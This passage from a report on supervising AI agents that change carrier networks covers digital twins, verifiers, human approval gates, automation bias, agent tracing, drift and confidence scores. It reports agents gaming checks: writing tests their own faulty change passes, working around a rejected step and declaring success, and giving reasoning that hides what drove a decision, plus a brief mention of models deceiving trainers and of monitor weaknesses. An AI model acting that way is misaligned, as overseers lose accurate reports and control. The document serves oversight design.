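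Carofiglio describes three ways to build a twin. A model like Batfish's can cover a large network but leaves out traffic. A simulation imitates devices and traffic with newly written code, and some recent versions use neural networks to predict delay and loss. An emulation runs router software on virtual machines, so it can reproduce behaviour that a model leaves out, but it needs a lot of computing power and handles little traffic. Carofiglio cites a limit of 1.6 megabits per second in the documentation for Cisco's emulator, and attributes such limits mainly to the vendors' virtual devices. Path B's full capacity is more than 60,000 times that limit, so the emulator could not reproduce its overload at full scale. Carofiglio would use all three methods, with emulation reserved for the part of the network that the change could affect.

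A twin gives misleading results when it doesn't reflect changes to the network. If an engineer fixes a fault by typing commands directly into a router, and the twin takes its configurations from a central database, the next agent will test its proposed change on a network without the fix. The twin should therefore read configurations from the routers themselves. Before a test, the supervision system can also compare the twin's forwarding tables with the real ones, and reject the test if they differ in the area of the change.

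### Agents that write configurations

Current studies suggest that a verifier helps an agent considerably, as long as the agent also knows the state of the network. *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025) tested an agent on a three-stage Clos network, a small data-centre design in which switches connect through a shared middle layer. The agent wrote its configurations in YANG, and the program pyang checked their syntax. Only 33 per cent of the outputs were valid without the check, but with it the agent corrected 87.5 per cent of the invalid ones within five attempts.

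Valid syntax was not enough. The study compared three versions of the agent, all with the syntax check:

| What the agent knew about the network | Correct configurations |
|---|---|
| Nothing, as it couldn't look up the network's state | 0% |
| The state as raw data | 46% |
| The state described in ordinary language | 77% |

The agent that couldn't look anything up invented details for every request. In the best version, the remaining errors included inconsistent addresses, devices with no configuration, and missing "deny" rules. Missing deny rules are the most worrying, because everything still works without them and only a test of isolation will reveal the error. The unrounded percentages match 6 and 10 successes out of 13, so the test set was probably very small.

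Other systems check more than the syntax of the agent's configuration. *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025) describes a verifier that builds the target network in software containers, applies the configuration, and tests whether neighbouring routers connect and selected endpoints can reach each other. The verifier's report is added to the next request to the model. If an interface is missing, for instance, the request includes instructions on where to attach it. This repeats until a configuration passes.

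Letting an agent retry until a configuration passes verification produces more correct configurations, but it also lets more faulty ones reach the network. Suppose 60 per cent of an agent's attempts are faulty, and the verifier accepts every correct configuration and one in ten faulty ones. With one attempt per task, 100 tasks produce 40 correct configurations and 6 faulty ones that pass. If the agent retries until something passes, and the fault rate stays the same, the result is about 87 correct configurations and 13 faulty ones. Feedback should improve later attempts, though it may also lead the agent to satisfy the test without fixing the underlying problem.

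Models still struggle with larger tasks. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, from April 2026, tests how well models repair faulty networks, using Batfish to compare each result with properties mined from the correct version. The models did worse as the amount of configuration text grew. When a network had several faults at once, they often diagnosed only some of them and repaired even fewer. An operator can give the agent fewer files, but might leave out the one that contains the cause. Live networks also lack the correct version needed for this scoring.

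Researchers are beginning to agree on how to score such agents. *A Framework to Evaluate LLM Agents for Network Configuration* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores them mainly by functional tests in an emulator, and uses scores for the agent's commands and reasoning only to explain its failures. This is sensible, since two quite different configurations can both be right. None of these studies shows how agents perform on a carrier's live network. Bilal and colleagues point out that a conventional verifier can justify having a gate without showing that an agent has used the gate successfully.

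### Meta's Confucius

The longest published record of use comes from Meta. *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Confucius, a framework for building network management applications from several cooperating agents. Confucius represents each job as a graph of steps with a fixed order, looks up information in stored documents, and calls Meta's existing management tools. For critical operations, it relies on the network validation methods Meta already uses. It also has its own validation framework to prevent changes that break something that used to work.

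Wang and colleagues report that Confucius had been in operation for two years and had more than 60 applications. That is good evidence that engineers at a very large company find such a system useful, but weaker evidence that it is safe, because an application that answers questions counts the same as one that writes router configurations. Neither figure measures how many faulty changes the agents proposed, how many the validation stopped, or how many got through. Those numbers matter because validation can fail, as it did in the 2021 outage, when a bug in Facebook's audit tool let a harmful command through. Wang and colleagues were also describing a system that Meta had built itself.

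### Swisscom's outage and Cisco's replay

Swisscom, the largest Swiss carrier, had an outage after a routine change meant to improve traffic routing. *Driving autonomous network operations* (Carofiglio, d'Souza et al., 2025) reports that Swisscom had tested the change in a dedicated physical laboratory. Outshift by Cisco, Cisco's unit for developing new products, says the change "passed all standard lab tests".

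The change had a mistake in redistribution, the copying of routes from one part of a network into another. One route was copied without its metric, the value routers use to compare routes. This caused a forwarding loop, in which routers pass packets around in a circle. The laboratory tests had also overlooked the change's effect on a service that depended on it.

In a four-month trial, Cisco built a digital twin from Swisscom's data and replayed a change on it. One agent assessed which services the change might affect, another planned the tests, and a third ran them on the twin with a formal verification tool. The test failed, as it should have. After the change was corrected, all tests passed.

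Two of the paper's four authors work for Cisco, which planned to build the system into its products, and two work for Swisscom. Swisscom's participation makes the account of the outage more credible, since companies rarely advertise their own mistakes. But the trial was designed to catch one failure whose cause was already known. It doesn't show that the planning agent would have written the right test before the outage, and the paper doesn't report how many other changes the system tested or how many false alarms it raised. The paper's claim of a "meaningful reduction" in outages is therefore a prediction.

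The case is also weaker evidence for using a twin than the paper suggests. Carofiglio and colleagues argue that physical laboratories can never fully reproduce a live network, but the first explanation they give for the outage is incomplete test coverage. A perfect twin with the same tests could have missed the loop too. A verifier can also find a loop without traffic data, though it could not find the overload of path B that way. When Outshift published its account, the two companies were still exploring how to use parts of the system in Swisscom's operations.

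### Safe before and after, unsafe in between

A change can start and end in a safe state yet pass through a dangerous one on the way. Suppose routers X and Y each have a link to a data centre. X currently sends its traffic through Y, and engineers want Y to send its traffic through X instead so that they can repair Y's link. A verifier would approve both configurations. But if the software changes Y first, Y sends packets to X while X is still sending them to Y, and the packets circle until they expire. Changing X first avoids this loop because X is already using its own link when Y starts sending it traffic.

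Bilal and colleagues regard such temporary violations as the real difficulty in deploying a new configuration. The supervision system can test every step in the planned order. Ten routers changed one at a time pass through nine intermediate states, but 1,022 are possible if the routers may change in any order. Convergence adds states that the operator can't fully control, because routers recompute their paths at different speeds. A test report should therefore give the order of the steps as well as the final diff, and the software that applies the change must follow that order.

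### Tests written by the agent that wrote the change

An agent that misunderstands a request may write the wrong change and then a test that the change passes. In the exam example, an agent that took "exam areas" to mean only the main hall would block the hall, test the hall and report success.

In an early measurement of this problem in chip design, *AutoVeriFix* (2025) had language models write both hardware designs and tests for them, then counted the designs that passed but didn't work. The false-pass rate was about 30 per cent with GPT-3.5 and between 22 and 29 per cent with GPT-4, but fell considerably when the system reported which parts of the design the tests had missed. Both models are old and the study covered chips rather than networks, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but network operators can also have their systems report what the tests missed.

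Giving the tests to a second model may not help. *Airavat* (2026), a study of agents for internet measurement, had four models from Anthropic and Google write 12 programs for the same task. All 12 failed to remove the default route, a catch-all entry that matches every address, so their results were wrong even though the code was valid. Airavat found the error by comparing the programs with practices from published research. One task can't show how often models share a mistake, but it does show that agreement between them is poor evidence of correctness. Cisco's design has the same weakness, because its separate agents for assessing, planning and running tests all used Llama 3.3. But a network engineer proposes the change in that design, so the agents are at least testing someone else's work.

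People can write the tests instead, but this takes time. In the *MeshAgent* (2026) user study, experienced network professionals often needed hours to answer their own questions about traffic accurately. Engineers could reasonably maintain a fixed set of tests for the most important properties, such as isolation, load and management access, and let the agent add tests for a particular change but not remove or weaken the fixed ones. They can also measure how good the tests are by planting known mistakes, such as a wrong netmask or a missing deny rule, in harmless trial diffs and counting how many the tests catch.

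## Human approval of changes

A change that has passed its tests may still be a bad idea, so operators hold some changes at an approval gate until a person approves them. The gate protects the network only if that person can tell a harmful change from a sound one. Studies of people reviewing AI advice and AI agents suggest that reviewers often can't, especially when they have many requests to read.

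### Which actions wait for a person

In ICON requirement CTL-4, Ma and colleagues call for a way to mark certain operations as needing explicit human approval. The operator decides which operations to mark. The requirement also includes a chain of designated people who receive approval requests in turn.

One way to decide which actions need human approval is to use Smith and Palin's risk classes. Low-risk actions, such as clearing a counter, have no lasting effect. Medium-risk actions, such as switching an interface on or off, cause a temporary disruption. High-risk actions cause significant disruption or a permanent change. By default, only high-risk actions need approval. For those, the agent must open a ticket with its proposal and wait.

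These risk classes don't work well in the three-path example. Raising path A's routing cost is high risk and needs human approval, but switching off A's interface is only medium risk, so an agent with that action on its allow list could do it without approval. Either action moves A's 70 Gb/s to path B, which doesn't have the capacity for it. Smith and Palin assign risk by type of command, but the harm here depends on where the traffic goes. An operator could add a rule requiring human approval for any action that would push another link above, say, 80 per cent of its capacity.

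In *A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop*, Cui, Xing and Zhang (2026) propose rating the risk of each proposed configuration separately. The rating depends on how much of the network the change affects, whether it modifies or deletes something, how sensitive the policy is, how confident the model is, and how often engineers have had to roll back past changes. Low-risk changes may go ahead automatically, medium-risk ones need a review, and high-risk ones need approval and a secondary verification. Including the scope of the change is an improvement, but a model can be confident and wrong, and at Rogers the risk algorithm rated the risk too low because of a clean history.

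### Approving an action, a plan or a class

Someone who approves each action just before it runs can use the latest measurements, but may not see how the steps combine. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless. On a network, one engineer might let an agent take a spare link out of service for a test, and an hour later a colleague might let it move traffic off the main link.

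Approving a whole plan makes such combinations easier to notice. Users also seem to read plans more critically. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of its individual requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach, so the rates don't measure how often people catch dangerous plans. A plan can go out of date while the agent carries it out, so the supervision system should tie the approval to the exact diffs and stop the agent if a step's result differs from the one in the plan.

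An operator can also approve a class of actions in advance, such as resetting sessions with customers on 40 named routers. This avoids delays, but nobody reviews each action, so the class must be defined narrowly. Users of Claude Code tend to define theirs broadly. By June 2026, about half of those working from the command line had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic puts rules that allow any command at 5 per cent, and rules that allow a whole programming language, which are nearly as permissive, at 43 per cent.

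For the link repair described earlier, an engineer could approve the plan the day before, then confirm the traffic move just before it starts. Session resets are suited to being approved as a class. An unplanned repair that could disrupt much of the network needs individual approval.

Approvers also need more options than yes and no. Ma and colleagues let them modify the pending actions, and some products already support this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers both a simple confirmation and a mode in which the person can change the details first. But an edit makes the earlier tests out of date. In an example from Cui and colleagues, the operator approves a plan to reroute voice calls but adds a limit of 400 megabits per second on the backup path. The system forwards the revised plan for deployment without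 testing it again, even though the limit would create a new fault if the calls needed 450 megabits per second.

A refusal has to be specific too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends separating the refusal of one action from the refusal of a whole approach. An agent told not to raise A's cost to 1,000 might propose 500 instead, which would move the same traffic. The approver should be able to rule out both with an answer such as "leave the traffic on A today".

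### What the approver needs to see

The table shows a full approval package for the three-path example. The loads are the ones used earlier, and the other details are invented.

| Item | What the approver reads |
|---|---|
| Diff | Raise the routing cost of A's outgoing interface from 10 to 1,000 |
| Reason | Customers report slow connections, and A is corrupting packets |
| Evidence | A has lost one packet in 1,000 since 09:10; last reading at 09:40 |
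| Test results | Syntax, policy, reachability and loops pass; no load test |
| Expected effect on other devices | B goes from 60 to 130 Gb/s, with a capacity of 100; C stays at 50 |
| Undo plan | Restore the cost to 10; traffic returns once the routers have recomputed their paths |
| If nobody acts | A goes on losing one packet in 1,000 |

The line on expected effects on other devices shows the danger. Without it, the approver would see a one-line diff with a true reason, sound evidence and an easy rollback, and would probably approve it. The missing load test would warn only an approver who knows why it matters. The last line shows that the change is not urgent, since leaving A alone loses about 0.07 Gb/s of traffic, while the change would make B drop at least 30 Gb/s. The approver could refuse, or ask for a version that splits A's traffic evenly between B and C.

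The supervision system should work out a change's expected effect itself, because an agent can't report the load on a component it forgot to check. Hossain and colleagues apply the same principle in their software, which takes its facts from a record of the commands the agent issued rather than from the agent's description of them.

A worked example from Cui and colleagues shows why approvers need to check descriptions against the actual configuration. An agent responds to an attack with a filter that blocks two groups of addresses. According to the text, the configuration also limits new connection requests, but the printed lines contain no such limit, and the operator in the example approves them. This is probably a drafting error, but approvers are supposed to catch this kind of mismatch.

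Unclear approval prompts have contributed to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. Because these are all reports of damage, they can't show how often a clear prompt prevented it.

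Hossain and colleagues tested how much it helps to give approvers better information. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of an approval screen, and each volunteer judged six legitimate and six harmful requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the command as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
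| The user's original restriction and a log of every step as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Better information more than halved the volunteers' approvals of harmful requests but doubled the time they took. Most of the reduction came from adding facts. The benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain, because the plausible range after statistical adjustment was from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. They were unpaid and judged office tasks such as email and procurement, so network engineers might do better on their own equipment. But half of the requests were harmful, and people may be less alert when harmful requests are rare.

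A clearer display can make people overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants using a new display of an agent's work found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully.

### How much review people can do

In a hypothetical carrier's network, agents make 400 proposals a day and a careful review of each takes five minutes. The reviews take about 33 hours a day, which would require more than four people working eight-hour shifts without breaks. If 1 per cent of the proposals are harmful, reviewers see four harmful proposals a day among 396 sound ones. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the harmful proposals still approve about 24 a month.

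If the carrier limited reviews to 30 seconds, the work would fall to 3 hours and 20 minutes a day. The catch rate would probably fall too, because half a minute is hardly enough to read the package above, let alone question it. Reviewers also reject good changes. If they did so as often as the volunteers with the best screen, they would block about 56 good changes a day, including some repairs that customers were waiting for.

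### Evidence that people approve too readily

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. An approver who accepts a wrong netmask makes an error of commission, while one who never asks about path B because the agent didn't mention it makes an error of omission.

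Users of automated systems make both errors in settings such as aviation and task monitoring, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. An operator should therefore make refusing a change as easy as approving it. If reviewers have to write a justification and phone a manager at night to refuse a change, more bad changes will go through.

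Experts can also be misled by a model's advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent when they used a language model. When the model's answer came with a supporting source, their uptake of correct advice rose from 34 to 77 per cent, but their resistance to wrong advice fell from 92 to 35 per cent. The physicians judged for themselves whether a source supported the answer, so some may have seen support for what they already believed. Still, the evidence in an approval package could make bad proposals more convincing as well as good ones.

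Other research suggests that experts may be less prone to automation bias when they work in their own field. Among the experiments collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. All four that did not find it used experts working on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine that did used online workers with no stake in the result. Network engineers reviewing their own network are more like the experts than the online workers. Many of them work to a deadline, though, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that research on whether time pressure worsens automation bias has produced mixed results.

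### What users of coding agents do

The largest sets of figures on approving agents' actions come from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in.

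When Claude Code does ask for approval, users nearly always agree. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93 per cent, and by August 2026 the company's figure was 97 per cent. A high rate alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. In the invented example above, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of proposals.

A controlled experiment is stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. If the carrier's reviewers caught 13.6 per cent of harmful changes, about 104 a month would get through instead of 24.

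Anthropic published this result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose. A network engineer who may have to repair the damage has more reason to read carefully, and a router change normally comes with a ticket and a diff instead of interrupting other work. The experiment is good evidence that repetition makes people less careful, but it gives a poor estimate of how many bad router changes an engineer would miss.

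Interrupting an agent works less well in network operations than in software development, which Anthropic notes is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and review software before release. If an engineer interrupts an agent after it has raised A's cost, it is too late to prevent the overload on B. Watching the agent therefore can't replace deciding beforehand whether to approve a change that moves traffic.

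Operators should also be careful about treating past approvals as permission for future changes. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. If software gives an agent more authority after 200 approvals in a row, the agent may gain that authority because its reviewers were tired.

### Ways to improve the review

Sending people fewer requests should leave them more attention for each. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 requests and then becomes steadily less reliable. When the system sent the reviewer every request, 57 per cent of the dangerous actions got through. The share fell to 42 per cent when it sent only the riskiest 64 per cent of requests. As Turan acknowledges, the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and no people took part.

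Sending reviewers fewer proposals also means that nobody reviews the rest. Suppose the carrier sends people only the riskiest 40 of its 400 daily proposals, which include three of the four harmful ones, and reviewers now catch 95 per cent of the harmful changes they see. Harmful changes from the risky group fall from 18 a month to between four and five. But the one harmful routine change each day now always gets through, so the total rises from 24 to about 35 a month. This may be worthwhile if a routine mistake only interrupts one customer for a minute, but not if the carrier has sorted the proposals wrongly.

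If two approvers each caught 80 per cent of harmful changes and made independent mistakes, about five a month would get through instead of the 24 with one approver. The second review would take another 33 hours a day. In practice, both may read the same misleading package, and each may rely on the other. If the second reviewer caught only half of what the first missed, 12 would get through. AWS made peer review mandatory after the Kiro incident but has published no figures on the effect. An operator can make the two reviews more independent by hiding the first decision from the second reviewer.

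Having people commit to an answer before they see the AI system's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. An approver could first see the fault and the current loads and write down where A's traffic would go. This takes time, so it suits the few changes that could cause a large outage.

Planting faulty proposals among real ones measures how often reviewers catch faults. The supervision system must be unable to carry out the planted changes, even if someone approves them. If reviewers catch 40 out of 50, their true detection rate is probably between 67 and 89 per cent, which is precise enough to show whether an assumed 80 per cent is realistic. Anthropic's experiment used the method this way. Planted faults have not been proven to make reviewers more careful, and staff may resent them if managers use the results to punish individuals.

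Software can also review the proposals. In Anthropic's experiment, its automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 that it missed, so a tired person reviewing what such a check lets through may add very little. The check did somewhat worse in an earlier test on real cases, missing 17 per cent of 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. It wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions.

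This check reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve a command. In the original design, it also doesn't read the results of those commands. This makes it harder to mislead with planted text, but it also means the check has no information about the load on path B. It could detect that nobody had asked the agent to change path A, but not that an authorised change would overload path B. To detect the overload, a network operator needs the verification tools described earlier. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

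### Does approval only shift the blame?

A network operator can use human approval to protect itself instead of the network. The approving engineer's name goes on the ticket, and if the change causes an outage, the company can call it human error. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains that an approver has to keep in mind the agent's goals, earlier actions, planned next steps and possible side effects. Current interfaces aren't designed to support this. It is unfair to hold an engineer responsible for missing the load on another part of the network if the approval request left it out and 60 other requests were waiting.

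However, responsibility can make people more careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that appear to affect the strength of automation bias. Even imperfect reviewers can prevent a lot of damage. Those in the invented example stop 96 harmful changes a month. The objection is strongest where approvers have no real power to refuse, because they have no time to read the changes or because managers treat every refusal as a delay.

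The approval record can help assign responsibility fairly. Cui and colleagues propose recording the time, the operator's decision, the final command and the information the model used. The record should also include the package exactly as the approver saw it and the number of requests waiting at the time. After an outage on path B, investigators could then tell whether the engineer had overlooked the 130 Gb/s figure or had never received it.

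## Watching the agent while it works

An approved change can still go wrong while the agent carries it out, so supervisors need to follow the work as it happens. Operators already collect plenty of monitoring data, but almost all of it describes the network's devices rather than the agent's reasons for acting.

### What ordinary monitoring leaves out

Most monitoring software collects counters from each device every few minutes through a protocol called SNMP, or receives a stream of updates through a newer one, YANG Push. Wu and colleagues point out that these tools can't capture an agent's reasoning or the context of its decisions. Operators can read a script's code to see why it acted, but an agent's reasoning is lost unless they record it during the run.

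In the three-path example, the router's log would show that the agent's account raised path A's cost, and telemetry would show path B dropping packets a few seconds later. The agent may have added up B's load wrongly, used an old figure, or never looked at B. The operator would fix each error differently, but the log would be the same in all three cases.

Ma and colleagues devote four of their ICON requirements to this gap:

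| Requirement | What supervisors must be able to see | Example for path A |
|---|---|---|
| OBS-1, trajectory | The agent's reasoning, plan, actions and observations, linked to each configuration diff | The reasoning that led to the cost of 1,000, and the loads after the change |
| OBS-2, provenance | How the agent understood the request, the evidence for each decision, and its confidence | The error count on A, and any reading of B's load |
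| OBS-3, health | Delays, failed operations, rollbacks, completed tasks and the amount of text the model processes | How often this agent's routing changes end in a rollback |
| OBS-4, audit | A log that nobody can alter, from which investigators can trace the cause of an outcome | Whether the request, the model's reasoning or a tool was at fault |

The first requirement produces a trajectory record, an ordered account of one run. The second reveals omissions, such as a decision about path A made without a reading from path B. Bilal and colleagues would also assess whether the agent's queries could distinguish one explanation from another, and whether the evidence justified the action.

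### Building a trace

Wu and colleagues suggest building these records with OpenTelemetry, an open standard that software companies use to follow a request through many programs. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and a link to the operation that caused it. The agent's whole run is the root span. Each model call, tool call and delegation to another agent becomes a child span, so the spans form a tree.

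The spans have standard names. Documentation from the monitoring company Honeycomb lists "chat" for a call to a model, "execute_tool" for a tool and "invoke_agent" for an agent. Here is an invented trace for the provisioning job described earlier, a private connection between offices in two cities:

| Step | Span | Recorded result | What a supervisor would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | invoke_agent: provisioning | 10:00:00 to 10:01:20, no error | The run counts as a success |
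| 1.1 | chat | Plan: find ports, check capacity, configure, test | |
| 1.2 | execute_tool: read inventory | Port 7 is free in the first city, port 3 in the second | |
| 1.3 | execute_tool: read load | 4 Gb/s spare, measured at 04:00 | **The reading is six hours old** |
| 1.4 | invoke_agent: configuration writer | Two diffs | **No child spans, so the second agent's work is invisible** |
| 1.5 | execute_tool: change first router | Accepted | |
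| 1.6 | execute_tool: change second router | Rejected, port 3 in use | **The service is half configured and the inventory is wrong** |
| 1.7 | chat | "Port 4 should be free" | **No reading supports this** |
| 1.8 | execute_tool: change second router | Accepted, on port 4 | **This is not the diff that a person approved** |
| 1.9 | execute_tool: send test packets | 10 of 10 returned | **The test ran between the routers, not the offices** |
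| 1.10 | chat | Service works, close the ticket | |

The root span shows no error because the agent found a way around the rejection. A supervisor who watched only the final status of each run would miss every problem in the table, and nobody can read every step of hundreds of runs a day. Software can instead apply simple rules to the spans, such as raising an alert when a reading is more than five minutes old or when one router rejects a change after another has accepted its part. The first alert would come at step 1.3, early enough for a supervisor to pause the run before it changed a router.

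### What the trace may lack

The default settings leave out the most useful part of a trace, the messages that the model receives and writes. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, software should record these messages only if the operator opts in, because they are likely to contain sensitive information. Without them, a trace shows that the model ran at step 1.7 and how much text it produced, but not that it guessed. An operator should turn this recording on and restrict who can read the messages.

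Tracing software normally sends a span only when the operation ends, so the root span arrives last and a tool call that hangs may not appear at all. For live supervision, the agent's software has to report each change both before and after making it, as Smith and Palin recommend. Many companies also save money by keeping only a sample of traces. That is reasonable for measuring delays, but an operator needs the complete record of every run that changed a device.

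Wu and colleagues identify two further gaps in OpenTelemetry. It has no native way to record an agent's reasoning or confidence as separate measures, or to mark a step as high-risk and awaiting a person's approval. An operator can add its own labels, but another vendor's tools may not support them. The conventions for agents could also still change. The software vendor TrueFoundry noted, in a copy from August 2026, that they remained in "Development" status.

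### Health measures and drift

An agent can also get worse so gradually that no single run looks alarming. Wu and colleagues call this drift. It can happen even when the model stays the same, for example because the network has changed or someone has added outdated instructions to the documents the agent consults. The model's supplier may also have replaced the model with a newer version. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model the software requested and the model that responded, so a supervisor can sometimes spot a replacement in the trace.

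Wu and colleagues distinguish four forms, each with its own warning signs:

| Form of drift | What gets worse | How an operator might detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | How well the agent achieves what people asked for | Compare results on live tasks with results on test tasks |
| Context | The relevance and accuracy of the information it uses | Check which documents and data it retrieves |
| Reasoning | Its planning and decisions | Track success rates and choice of tools |
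| Collaboration | Its work with tools and other agents | Track how often those interactions succeed |

The health measures from OBS-3 provide a simple test. Suppose operators have had to roll back 3 per cent of an agent's changes over the long run, but 9 of its latest 100. If each change still had an independent 3 per cent chance of being rolled back, 9 or more rollbacks would occur in only about 1 in 310 batches of that size, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

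The same calculation shows what the test misses:

| Alarm rule | False alarms if the rate is still 3% | Chance of catching a rise to 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more rollbacks in 100 changes | 3.1% of batches | 39% |
| 9 or more in 100 | 0.3% | 15% |
| 27 or more in 500 | 0.3% | 74% |

An operator with 50 agents that each make 100 changes a month would get about 19 false alarms a year under the first rule and two under the second. But the second rule would usually miss a doubling of the rollback rate, and the third needs five months of changes. To find out sooner, the operator can give the agent the same test tasks every week and whenever the model changes.

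An alarm doesn't identify the cause. The nine rollbacks may all come from one night when a faulty router update made every change fail. If so, they aren't independent and the calculation doesn't apply. The agent may also have received harder work, or engineers may have become quicker to reverse its changes. A falling rollback rate can be a sign of trouble too, because the checks may have stopped finding faults. As Wu and colleagues note, drift seldom produces a failure event and current methods find it only in retrospect, so these tests can't replace alerts on individual runs.

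### Stated reasoning

A trajectory record contains the reasoning the model wrote, which may differ from whatever produced its decision. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested models on questions with hints. When the models used a hint, they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 20 per cent of the time, according to *Mind the GAP* (2026). Similarly, an agent might choose a repair because an old ticket suggested it, then write a justification that cites only the alarm.

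The written reasoning may even come after the decision. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) tests whether a model has already chosen a tool call before it writes its reasons. The experimenters look for the internal signal associated with the call, suppress or add it, and observe how the reasoning changes.

An agent's statement of what it will do is more reliable. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker, where software can check each decision against a rule that compares the chance of winning with the price of staying in. When the models had to state their decision on a separate line, Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted it with its action only 0.7 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-Reasoner 1.4 per cent.

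The step from reasoning to decision was weaker. In a third of the Haiku errors that Wang could classify, the model gave plausible numbers and the correct rule, then made a decision that didn't follow from them. Nearly all of these errors were too cautious. When Wang told the model to apply the rule mechanically, such errors fell from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of its decisions. For DeepSeek, they made up only 8 per cent of the errors he could classify. These percentages come from poker and won't apply to routing, but operators can use the same method.

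Operators can require the agent to put its figures, its rule and its decision in separate fields, and let ordinary software compare them. If the fields for path B read "load after change 130, capacity 100, proceed", the software can reject the change without interpreting any prose. Wang also shows why the fields should be separate. A program that searched the models' free text for their decisions reported mismatches in 22 to 26 per cent of cases, mostly because it picked out an option the model had mentioned and rejected.

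However, a decision can pass this check if it follows correctly from a wrong number. In nearly a third of the decisions where Haiku stated its chance of winning, its estimate was off by more than 15 percentage points. An agent with the incomplete load figures described earlier would write "load after change 95" and pass the check.

An agent's stated reasoning is still worth reading for signs of trouble. *Mind the GAP* looks for runs in which the model's reasoning mentions a risk and the agent makes a forbidden tool call anyway. Software can search for such runs with little effort, but only by matching wording and only for models whose reasoning is visible. Supervisors should act on reasoning that reveals a problem, but shouldn't accept reassuring reasoning as proof that a change is safe. Research has also shown that models can behave deceptively towards the people who train them.

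### Confidence scores

In ICON's architecture, an agent pauses its task and calls a person when its confidence falls below a set threshold. This works only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks. After an agent finished a task, a second agent built on the same model reviewed the result and estimated the probability that it was correct.

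| Model | Average estimate | Tasks actually solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates also barely separated good work from bad. When one success and one failure were picked at random, the success had the higher score 51 to 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. An operator could use its own records to correct the average estimate, and for GPT this nearly eliminated the average error. But the correction doesn't change how the jobs rank, so the operator still wouldn't know which ones to send to a person.

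Confidence during a run was no better a guide to success. Estimates fell as work progressed in 71 per cent of GPT's tasks and 97 per cent of Claude's, but they fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Agreement between models didn't help either. Before starting, the three models predicted the same outcome for 87 per cent of tasks, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right.

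Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs helped somewhat. Under ordinary review, 72 per cent of failed tasks scored at least 70 per cent, so a threshold of 70 per cent would have let them through. With the bug-hunting instruction, that share fell to 45 per cent, but the cost per task roughly doubled.

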